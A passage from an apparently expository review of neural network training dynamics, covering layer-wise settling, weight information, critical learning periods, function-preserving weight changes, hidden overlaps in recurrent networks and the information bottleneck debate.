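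The remainder departed from the linear picture, in which a mode of strength zero fades. Each update moves every neuron along the same example x, and by related amounts, because the neurons share the error. Over many updates, this builds up a pattern across the hidden layer even in the part of x that is random and irrelevant to the target. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the strongest such pattern grew to about 63 on a scale where random initial weights reach about 4. It made up only 5.5% of the remainder's variance, but its variance was 40% as large as the signal part's.

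That structure may raise test error. In a network with 300 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, freezing the directions of the remainder gave a lower test error than training them. Freezing also stopped the remainder from growing overall, so Demir and Doğan cannot attribute the whole gain to the structure. The experiment requires knowing the relevant direction in advance, so it can serve as a diagnostic but not as a way to train real networks. Their proofs cover smooth activation functions, and the evidence for ReLU comes only from simulations.

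### Do early layers settle before late ones?

In the balanced linear solution, the network learns modes in sequence but both layers at the same pace, since w₁ and w₂ grow together. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) found that early layers learned fastest in image classifiers. Researchers had previously expected them to learn slowest, because the error signal can shrink as it travels back through the network.

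Raghu and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for many inputs at one checkpoint and again at the end of training. For each recording, they kept the directions that account for 99% of the variance. They then found the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate most strongly, and averaged the correlations. An average near 1 means that the layer already has its final representation at that checkpoint, up to a linear transformation. On CIFAR-10, in both a convolutional network (which slides small filters across the image) and a ResNet, layers nearer the input generally reached their final state sooner, except at the very top of the network. The researchers then froze the layers one by one during training, starting nearest the input, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

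Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, found the same order without using linear correlation. They trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images) and estimated the mutual information between each layer during training and the layers of the finished network. The estimates rose quickly for shallow layers and gradually for deep ones.

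Both measures show when a layer comes close to its final state, not when it becomes useful. A layer that barely changes from its random initialization would appear to settle immediately. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists competing explanations: shallow layers stay close to their initial weights, the loss is smoother with respect to them, or their gradients vanish as the loss falls. It is unclear whether the shallow layers stop changing because they have reached a good state or because they no longer receive a usable error signal. Freezing the early layers worked in those classifiers, which suggests that training them further was at least unnecessary.

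In language models, it is less clear that layers settle from the bottom up. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, by describing each layer with a dictionary of typical activations. Only the first two layers had settled before the end of training. The paper also cites a 2024 study that found the bottom-up order in Pythia using a different similarity measure, so how clearly the order appears may depend on the measure.

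Some results count against a general rule that networks build their representations from the bottom up. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), a transformer with one attention layer learned to recognise a simple formal language, and its output layer learned before its attention weights did. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked the effective number of dimensions that each layer's representations occupy. This number collapsed during training, and in all 32 combinations of task and model size it fell lowest in the layers nearest the output. In one small model it was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. After the model had acquired the ability, the middle layers regained dimensions while the last layer stayed narrow. These figures do not refute the earlier findings, because they show which layers collapse most, and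 a layer can collapse early and settle late.

### Information in the weights

A network stores what it has learned from its training data only in its weights. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, measure this stored information as the mutual information I(w; D) between the final weights w and the training set D. They treat both as random, because another draw of the data or another run of training would give different weights. If the weights were constant or pure noise, I(w; D) would be zero. At the other extreme, the weights could memorise the whole dataset.

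A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gets one of ten labels at random, the network must store log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per label. Fitting them all takes about 166,000 bits, and twice as many images would take twice as many bits. With real labels, the number of bits needed levels off as the dataset grows, because the network can learn the regularities that connect images to labels.

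Achille and Soatto add the cost to the loss:

total = prediction loss + β × I(w; D)

Memorising a random label lowers the prediction loss by as much as it raises the information, so it lowers the total loss only if β, the weight on the information term, is below 1. In experiments with an approximate version of this loss, networks trained on random labels changed sharply from memorising the labels to failing to fit them, at a β close to the predicted value of 1.

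The approximation is necessary because the exact quantity requires the distribution of weights over all possible datasets. Achille and Soatto treat each weight as multiplied by random noise of level αᵢ, and obtain the bound

I(w; D) ≤ −½ Σ ln αᵢ + C

A weight that must be set precisely tolerates little noise, so it counts as holding more information. Cutting its noise level to a quarter adds ½ ln 4 nats, or one bit. Because the constant C is arbitrary, we can use the formula only to compare two sets of weights, not to find the number of bits in either.

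Under the same noise model, reducing the information in the weights also limits how much information a layer's activations can carry about the input. Achille and Soatto link this to the compression phase that other researchers had proposed. The limit can be loose when there are several layers. Ordinary training does not include the extra term, but Achille and Soatto argue that the randomness of small batches has a similar effect.

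### Critical learning periods

If the weights store what training put there, the order of the training data may matter. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* by simulating an infant's cataract. They shrank the 32 × 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10 to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for a chosen number of epochs and on clear images for 160 more, the same number they used for a network trained only on clear images.

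If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much worse, with up to three times the error. To find when the network was most sensitive, the researchers blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point. Blurring did the most damage when it started around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and little or none when it started late.

Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels early in training left no lasting damage. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, which suggests that the blurred images wrongly taught the network that fine detail doesn't exist. The damage from blurring was greater in deeper networks. It also appeared in a ResNet, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and under a constant learning rate.

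To look inside the network, Achille and colleagues used the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how much the predictions would change if the weights shifted slightly. They summed it over the weights of a layer or of the whole network:

tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to label y for image x, the gradient is taken with respect to the weights, and y is drawn at random from the network's own predictions. The quantity measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the weights, not a number of bits. It rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still improving slightly. The network's vulnerability to blurring followed the same pattern.

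Normally the middle layers had the largest share of the Fisher information. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, the largest share was in the top layers, and the middle layers did not regain it when training switched to clear images. If the blurring stopped earlier, some of the information moved back to the middle layers. The blurring also affected the network's final accuracy.

Later work found the damage less permanent than these experiments suggested. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the drop with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate shrank by 3% per epoch, to about a twentieth of its initial value after 100 epochs. Resetting the rate to its original value when the clear images arrived almost closed the gap, and larger resets worked better than small ones. The 2017 experiments used a low constant rate of 0.001, so small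 steps could have been part of the cause there too. However, when only some classes had been blurred, Pawlak found that the network could still confuse classes even if its overall accuracy was high.

Not every early deprivation produces a critical period. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, delayed a model's exposure to a second language and found no critical period. One appeared only when, partway through training, they added a term that made the model less able to change.

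Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, reported that deep linear networks have critical periods for combining two sources of data, while shallow ones do not. Their 2023 paper, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, offers one mechanism, using a linear network that sends one input through two parallel pathways and adds their outputs. Each pathway's strength for a mode grows at a rate proportional to a power of that strength times the remaining error. A pathway with a head start grows faster and leaves little error for the other to learn from.

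One experiment trained a network with two four-layer pathways and blocked learning in one of them for the first 150 epochs. The open pathway learned every mode, and the blocked one never caught up. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only the weaker modes, which the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference. The combined output still came to match the target, whichever pathway had learned the modes. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that this competition between pathways depends on an artificial defect in one half of the network, for which the other half compensates, so it does not explain why a whole network might lose its ability to learn.

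## Networks with the same function but different hidden layers and different learning

In Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway networks, the finished function did not show which pathway had learned the modes. Two ordinary single-pathway networks can likewise compute the same function while their hidden layers represent inputs differently, and they can respond differently to further training.

### Changing the hidden layer but not the output

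A linear network with two layers of weights computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden layer holds h = W₁x. Let Q be any invertible matrix of matching size. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output as it was:

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

But the hidden layer now holds Qh instead of h. Q can rotate, stretch or shear the representations, and the second layer undoes the change.

Suppose the input is two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is x₁. Three networks, each with two hidden neurons, solve this task exactly.

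| Network | Hidden neurons | Output | Bits about the input | Bits about x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ and 0 | first neuron | 1 | 0 |
| B | x₁ and x₂ | first neuron | 2 | 1 |
| C | x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | first minus second | 2 | 1 |

Network C is network B after an exchange with the matrix Q, whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The exchange changes the distances between inputs in the hidden layer. In B, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.83 apart, and so are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In C, the first pair is 4.47 apart and the second is 2 apart. But an invertible Q keeps distinct inputs distinct, so it can't change the number of bits.

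Networks A and B differ in how many bits of information their hidden layers hold about the input. A's hidden layer discards x₂, while B's keeps it and B's second layer doesn't use it. The function therefore sets only a minimum on how much information the hidden layer holds about the input. By the data processing inequality, the hidden layer of every network that outputs x₁ must hold at least that one bit.

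Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error, provided that the hidden layer is wide enough not to be a bottleneck. They divide input directions into those relevant to the task, those that vary in the training data but are irrelevant, and those that never occur in the data. The first layer can pass on the irrelevant directions almost freely, but if it mixes them into the neurons that carry the relevant ones, as it does with x₂ in network C, the second layer has to cancel them.

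### A hidden layer in the shape of an elephant

Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution by what each keeps as small as possible, measuring size by a sum of squares.

| Class | What is as small as possible | Hidden layer on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Only the training error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations plus second-layer weights | Fixed, up to rotation and reflection |
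| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers | Fixed, up to rotation and reflection |

General linear solutions have to agree only on the training data, so they can give different outputs for inputs with components absent from that data. Least-squares solutions all compute the same function on every input, so comparing them is the stricter test of whether a function determines its hidden layer. The function does not determine it, because the hidden layers of least-squares solutions can vary as much as those of general linear solutions.

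Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this is with a task in which a network learns where several items fit in a branching hierarchy. Each input is a random vector representing an item, and the target marks the branches the item belongs to. They chose weights that solve the task and also arrange the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant.

They then computed the representational similarity matrix, HᵀH, where each column of H is one item's representation. Each entry is the inner product of two items' representations, which measures their similarity. The elephant's matrix had plenty of structure, but none of it came from the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic. In the two minimum-norm classes, a plot of the raw activations also looks arbitrary, because any rotation is allowed. But rotations don't change inner products, and the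 training data completely determine the similarity matrix, which makes these representations task-specific. In the minimum representation-norm class, items close together in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm class, the matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

Trained networks often have hidden layers that reflect their task, so something must favour them. In these linear networks, the reason can't be better performance on new data, because the test error depends only on the product W₂W₁, which can be the same whether or not the hidden layer reflects the task.

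Robustness to noisy inputs fails as an explanation for the same reason. If random noise with variance σ² is added to every component of the input, the expected loss rises by

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers are almost arbitrary.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. With noise variances chosen to simplify the formula, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss rises by a constant plus

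(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

Here P is the number of training examples and X is the matrix of inputs. The two layers now contribute separately to the sum. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, so robustness to noise in the weights does require the hidden layer to be task-specific.

Noise in the input raises the error of all three small networks equally, but noise in the weights affects them differently. If independent noise with a small variance v is added to every weight, including those equal to zero, the average squared error rises by about 3v in network A, 4v in B and 7v in C. The error rises more in B than in A because B keeps x₂, and noise in the second layer lets some of it through to the output. It rises most in C because C relies on two larger quantities cancelling exactly.

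Training does not usually add noise to the weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods favouring small weights could have a similar effect, but they stress that this is a bias of particular training methods, not a general principle. Their analysis covers every solution, regardless of how a network reaches it.

### The nonlinear tests

A ReLU network allows fewer weight changes that preserve its function exactly, because the activation function comes between the two weight matrices and a general Q would change which neurons are on. Reordering the neurons still preserves the function, and so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. This rescaling doesn't move the neuron's boundary, so the tiles stay where they were.

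Two further changes add neurons. One adds a nuisance neuron, which has arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the hidden layer can hold extra information that never reaches the output. The other duplicates a neuron and gives each copy half of the original outgoing weights. The incoming weights can also change freely along input directions absent from the training data, but this preserves the function only on inputs with no component in those directions.

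Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, starting from small weights, which gave a task-specific hidden layer. They then altered the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit for every training image the same. This is a weaker condition than keeping the function the same, since the class probabilities could change. In a separate test, the exact exchanges alone also made the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

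To test robustness, Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random starting points and applied the changes to each. Under input noise, only the changes along unused input directions hurt performance. Under weight noise, the networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicated neurons got worse faster than the originals. Those with duplicated neurons held up better than the other two because some of the noise averaged out between copies. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. These results match the linear theory, but they come from one small architecture and a chosen set of changes. Braun and colleagues also note that nobody can yet describe all the solutions of a general nonlinear network.

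Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden layers, which complicates comparisons between them. In simulations of linear networks, Braun and colleagues let the weights drift at random among solutions that compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer soon failed, although the network's output never changed. How well linear regression could predict one network's hidden layer from another's depended mainly on the networks' classes of solution, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

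*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures for comparing neural networks. It points out that if two classifiers give different outputs, their representations must differ in at least one layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But classifiers with dissimilar representations can still give similar outputs.

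Whether two hidden layers count as different also depends on the measure. Raghu and colleagues, whose SVCCA measure appeared in the previous section, argued for ignoring every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer can undo it. By that standard, networks B and C have the same hidden layer. The survey also reports two objections. When a layer has more neurons than the comparison has inputs, all full-rank representations can count as equivalent. Training is also sensitive to linear transformations, so two layers that are equivalent for the current output may lead to different learning later.

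### One picture from two kinds of network

The elephants are artificial because they came from a researcher's deliberate search for strange weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks from two real search processes.

One process was Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returned the pixel's colour. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT started with small networks and randomly altered the ones visitors selected, occasionally adding neurons and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

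Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then trained a network with the same layered architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, each using all 65,536 pixels, the trained network's picture looked the same as the original.

The inputs form a grid, so each neuron's activations across the pixels can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden neurons showed irregular, high-frequency patterns, and the skull became symmetric only at the output.

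Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and observed how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. They found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. In the apple's evolved network, a single weight swung the stem. They say the trained networks have a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that the network builds the same regularity several times in separate pieces, and the pieces interfere with things that should be independent.

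Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the order is present in the trained network but spread across its neurons, as it would be after an exchange with a rotation Q. Redrawing each layer along the directions in which its activations varied most made the patterns only slightly more orderly. The contrast remained when they moved the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on how the neurons are oriented. Networks with only ReLU neurons also looked fractured.

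The cause of the contrast is harder to establish, because the two processes differed in much more than gradient descent. In the evolutionary process, people chose pictures without a fixed target, the networks started small and grew, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before any picture resembled a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT had to match Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people making the choices. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target may be a cause, at least as much as gradient descent.

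Later experiments show that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, drew new values for its other weights and trained it again. Many hidden neurons became symmetric. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining patterns clearer. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make them clearer.

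To score a network, Do and colleagues disturbed each weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. For each of three pictures, the score peaked at an intermediate depth. The score depends on the vision-language model's answers, and the experiments used only small fully connected networks.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead added a second term to the loss that penalised the network for hidden activations an autoencoder could not reconstruct. An autoencoder is a network that has to reconstruct its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. With this penalty, networks trained on the Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden layers and almost the same output.

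Sheppard and colleagues then trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97. With weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small, adding the new term cut the training steps needed for 99% accuracy on unseen problems by a factor of about 12. Each step takes more computation, because it also runs and updates the autoencoder. The result suggests that more regular hidden layers help learning, but the new term changes the whole course of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hidden-layer organisation in networks that already compute the same function.

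*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures instead of people. Its skull network fell between the original Picbreeder skull and the gradient-trained one. The hidden layers were much less fractured than those of the gradient-trained skull, but did not separate neatly into features such as the eyes or mouth.

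Picture networks are very different from language models. A picture network sees every possible input during training, so the experiment cannot test how it would handle new ones. Kumar and colleagues support the comparison with examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 did not make that mistake. Such errors are differences in the function, so they can't show that two language models with the same function are organised differently inside. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that more data, other architectures or changes to training might reduce the fracturing. The experiment does show that two ways of finding weights can lead to almost the same function with very different hidden layers.

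### Two weights, one function and different learning

The smallest example of different learning is a network with one hidden neuron and no activation function, y = w₂w₁x. With weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), it returns its input unchanged. The loss is half the squared error, the input is 1 and the new target is s. With p for the product w₁w₂ and time in units of τ, the single-mode equations of Saxe and colleagues give the rate at which the function changes:

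dp/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − p)

Both networks start with the same error, s − 1, but the multiplier is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. If the target is 3, the product therefore starts to rise about 50 times as fast in the second.

The difference w₁² − w₂² keeps its initial value for any target because both squares change at the same rate, 2p(s − p). The table shows the two networks, and a third with the unequal weights swapped, training toward a target of 3.

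| Initial w₁, w₂ | w₁² + w₂² at the start | w₁² − w₂² throughout | Time until p = 2 | Final w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.231 | 1.732, 1.732 |
| 10, 0.1 | 100.01 | 99.99 | 0.007 | 10.004, 0.300 |
| 0.1, 10 | 100.01 | −99.99 | 0.007 | 0.300, 10.004 |

The first network follows the balanced learning curve of the previous section. The other two share a much faster curve, but they learn in different layers. In the second network, the hidden activation hardly changes, from 10 to 10.004, and nearly all the learning happens in the output weight. In the third, the hidden activation triples while the output weight stays almost the same. Even a complete record of the function during training would not show which layer had learned.

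The multiplier also measures sensitivity to noise in the weights. Adding independent noise with variance v to each weight raises the expected squared error on the original task by v(w₁² + w₂²) + v², so the networks that learn fastest here are also the most sensitive to this noise.

In larger linear networks, the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ takes the place of w₁² − w₂² and stays constant under gradient flow. If Q is a rotation, the exchange alters the hidden layer but not how the function changes during training, while a Q that stretches some directions generally alters both.

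The difference w₁² − w₂² is exactly constant only for infinitely small steps. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate η and error e multiplies it by 1 − η²e². This factor is very close to 1 for small steps, and the difference stops changing once the error is zero. If random noise is added to the targets, the error never settles at zero, so the difference keeps shrinking slowly even after the network has learned the task.

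### Visible and invisible quantities

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, carry this reasoning over to recurrent networks, whose hidden activity feeds back into itself over time. Their simplest network has N neurons and no activation function:

dh/dt = −h + (1/N) u (vᵀh) + m x(t)

output = (1/N) zᵀh

Here h is the list of activations and x(t) is the input signal. The vector m brings the input into the network, z reads out the result, and u and v define the feedback. The feedback matrix uvᵀ has rank 1, so it always pushes the activity along the direction u.

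If the activity starts at zero, it can only ever be a mixture of m and u:

h(t) = κₘ(t) m + κᵤ(t) u

Two coordinates, κₘ and κᵤ, thus replace N activations. How they change, and what the output is, depends on four numbers, which Ger and Barak call loss-visible overlaps. The overlap of two vectors a and b is σ with the subscript ab, or (1/N)aᵀb:

dκₘ/dt = −κₘ + x

dκᵤ/dt = −κᵤ + σ_vm κₘ + σ_vu κᵤ

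output = σ_zm κₘ + σ_zu κᵤ

Four vectors have ten overlaps, counting each vector's overlap with itself. The overlap of m with itself, for example, is its squared length divided by N, written ‖m‖². Six of the ten don't appear in these equations: σ_mu, σ_zv, ‖m‖², ‖u‖², ‖v‖² and ‖z‖². These six are loss-invisible, meaning that changing them while keeping the other four fixed doesn't change the output or the loss.

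They matter as soon as training starts. Gradient flow adjusts the four vectors, and this moves the visible overlaps according to

rate of change of σ = −G × (gradient of the loss with respect to σ)

where σ is the list of the four visible overlaps and G is a 4 × 4 matrix made up entirely of invisible ones. Leaving out a common factor of 1/N, its first row is

‖m‖² + ‖z‖², σ_mu, σ_zv, 0

The first entry has the same role as w₁² + w₂² in the two-weight network, so the overlap σ_zm changes quickly when the vectors m and z are long. The other entries couple the overlaps, so a slope of the loss along one visible overlap also changes others. The invisible overlaps also change during training, and all ten overlaps together form a closed system. Ger and Barak can therefore compute the whole course of learning from the overlaps' initial values and the task, without tracking each of the N neurons.

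### A pair that differs only when trained

Ger and Barak built two such networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones, notably σ_mu and ‖u‖². Given the same input, the networks' coordinates κₘ(t) and κᵤ(t), outputs and losses were identical. Adding noise to the input did not reveal a difference between them either.

The activations of the individual neurons need not be identical. They are κₘm + κᵤu, and the vectors m and u can differ between the two networks even when the coordinates don't. The average squared activation is

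κₘ²‖m‖² + κᵤ²‖u‖² + 2κₘκᵤσ_mu

For instance, if both coordinates are 1, ‖m‖² is 1 and σ_mu is 0, the average is 2 in a network with ‖u‖² = 1 and 5 in one with ‖u‖² = 4. The two networks have the same activity in two coordinates, but a recording of all the neurons could reveal the difference in ‖u‖² before any training.

The researchers then trained both networks to act as a simple filter whose response to a brief pulse fades at a set rate. The networks' outputs soon diverged, and only one network's loss plateaued before falling. The ten-overlap theory predicted both loss curves. Ger and Barak propose using learning as a probe, since it can reveal differences in connectivity when an experimenter can record only behaviour.

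### Do the invisible quantities remember earlier training?

Invisible overlaps can vary without affecting the output, so they might keep a trace of what a network learned before. To test this, Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, and then on A again. Both tasks used the filter, with a decay rate of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

Under ordinary gradient descent with small steps, there was no trace. After the return to task A, all ten overlaps, including the six invisible ones, were back at the values they had reached the first time. The reason is again a conserved quantity, the matrix

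K = zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ

which stays constant under gradient flow. K imposes four independent constraints on the ten overlaps. Those would not be enough by themselves to fix all six invisible overlaps once the four visible ones have returned, and Ger and Barak's derivation also relies on a symmetry of the filter task. The complete lack of memory should therefore not be taken as a rule for all linear networks and tasks.

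The researchers then kept training on task A but added random noise to the targets. K and the invisible overlaps began to drift, and ‖u‖² fell steadily. The visible overlaps mostly stayed where they were, except for σ_zu and σ_vm, which can drift towards each other because the filter task fixes only their product. This resembles the two-weight network, where noisy targets shrink the imbalance without changing the function. Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, also broke the conservation. After training with Adam on A, B and A again, the invisible overlaps settled at new values.

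Adding an activation function changes which quantities are visible in the output. Ger and Barak used a smooth, S-shaped function whose average slope depends on how strongly the neurons are active. The output then also depends on ‖m‖², ‖u‖² and σ_mu, so only σ_zv, ‖v‖² and ‖z‖² remain invisible. The conservation law of the linear network no longer applies.

The test for memory in this case used ten simulated pairs of networks with identical starting values. One member of each pair first learned to hold the sign of the latest input pulse, and the other learned to add up noisy evidence. Both then learned the same third task. A simple classifier was used to predict from the overlaps which task had come first. With a little noise added to the values to hide tiny differences from incomplete training, the classifier did no better than chance using the visible overlaps, but it could still identify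 the first task using the invisible ones.

That is stronger evidence for memory in the reduced equations than in actual networks, because the simulation tracked the ten overlaps, not individual neurons. The equations are exact for nonlinear networks only in the limit of infinitely many neurons with normally distributed weights. Ger and Barak found that training kept the weights close to that distribution when the learning rate was small, but that the theory failed with larger steps or with Adam.

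### What carries over to large networks

A ReLU network of any depth can compute the same function with different hidden layers, because its neurons can be reordered, rescaled or duplicated, and nuisance neurons can be added. In some parts of a transformer, the hidden activations can also be transformed by any invertible matrix Q without changing the function. In standard attention, each head multiplies the tokens' activations by one matrix, takes a weighted sum over tokens and multiplies the result by another matrix. There is no activation function between the two matrices, so multiplying the first by Q and the second by Q⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged.

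Because rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the loss unchanged, gradient flow also conserves the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. This holds in both shallow and deep ReLU networks, as long as training has no weight decay or other penalty on the weights.

Most large models are trained in ways that break these laws. With weight decay, the difference w₁² − w₂² in the small example shrinks exponentially. With Adam, the first step moves each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. The product then changes by about 2η from (1, 1) and 10.1η from (10, 0.1), so the gap in speed falls from a factor of 50 to about 5. The general result that current outputs don't determine future learning is therefore more likely to hold for large models than any particular conservation law.

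The division into four visible and six invisible overlaps applies to rank-1 linear recurrent networks. A network with rank-r feedback has 2r + 2 vectors and (r + 1)(2r + 3) overlaps, which is 21 overlaps for rank 2 and 253 for rank 10. Ger and Barak also trained the vectors u and v directly, whereas many researchers train the full feedback matrix. No comparably short list of quantities is known that would predict the course of a language model's further training.

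The existence of strange solutions does not show that training finds them. Small initial weights and weight decay both favour solutions with small norms, which in the linear theory have task-specific hidden layers. Networks trained in similar ways may therefore resemble one another much more than the strange solutions suggest. We still have to measure a network's activations to find out which of the possible hidden layers it has.

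## The information plane and the dispute over a compression phase

A hidden layer can have thousands of activations for every input, and they change during training. Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University and his colleagues proposed summarising each layer by two numbers, its mutual information with the input and with the target. Their measurements suggested that a network first learns its task and then spends most of its training discarding information it does not need. Other researchers soon challenged almost every part of that account.

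### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to extract from an input X only what matters for a target Y. It looks for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

Each bit T holds about the input adds 1 to the total, and each bit it holds about the target subtracts β. The four-input network from the first section, with "above zero" as the target, shows how β changes the best choice.

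| Representation | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Total for β = 2 | Total for β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First layer | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Second layer | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 2, the second layer is best because it holds only the target. With β = 0.5, the penalty for keeping information about the target outweighs the benefit, so the best representation is a constant.

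Because the input fully determines the target here, no value of β makes it uniquely optimal for T to keep only part of the information about the target. By the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), so the objective I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y). If β is below 1, this bound is never negative, and a constant T achieves the minimum of zero. If β is above 1, the minimum is (1 − β) H(Y), which T reaches by encoding exactly the target. A gradual trade-off between the two terms requires labels that the input does not fully determine.

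Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the objective to deep networks. They treated each hidden layer as a single variable T and placed it on the information plane, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other. Neither value can rise from one layer to the next, so the layers form a path from the input to the output. The best values any representation could reach form a curve on the same plot, and a layer's distance from this curve shows how efficient it is. The path they drew was hypothetical rather than measured.

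They also argued that compression helps a network to generalise, that is, to do well on new data. If a representation takes K different values, an estimate of I(T;Y) from n examples can be wrong by an amount of order

K |Y| / √n

where |Y| is the number of classes. Tishby and Zaslavsky set K at about 2 to the power I(X;T). Removing one bit about the input then halves the possible error, as would four times as many examples. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, but the bound supports less than that. It guarantees a small error for a strongly compressed layer without ruling one out for an uncompressed layer.

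### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured these paths during training on a task small enough to list every input. Each input is a pattern of 12 binary values representing points on a sphere, so there are 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits of entropy. The label depends on a property of the pattern that rotating the sphere doesn't change, and this symmetry sorts the patterns into 64 groups. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby set a threshold on that property so that about half the patterns fell on each side, then made the labels slightly random. The input still determined almost all of the label, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits.

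Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby usually trained a fully connected network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that flattens out near −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) with no penalty on the weights.

To measure information, they sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. A layer's state becomes a list of interval numbers, one for each neuron. Every input produces exactly one list, so the measured I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs produce different lists, and 11 bits if exactly two inputs share each list. They computed I(T;Y) from the same lists over all the inputs, including those outside the training set, so it also reflects performance on new data.

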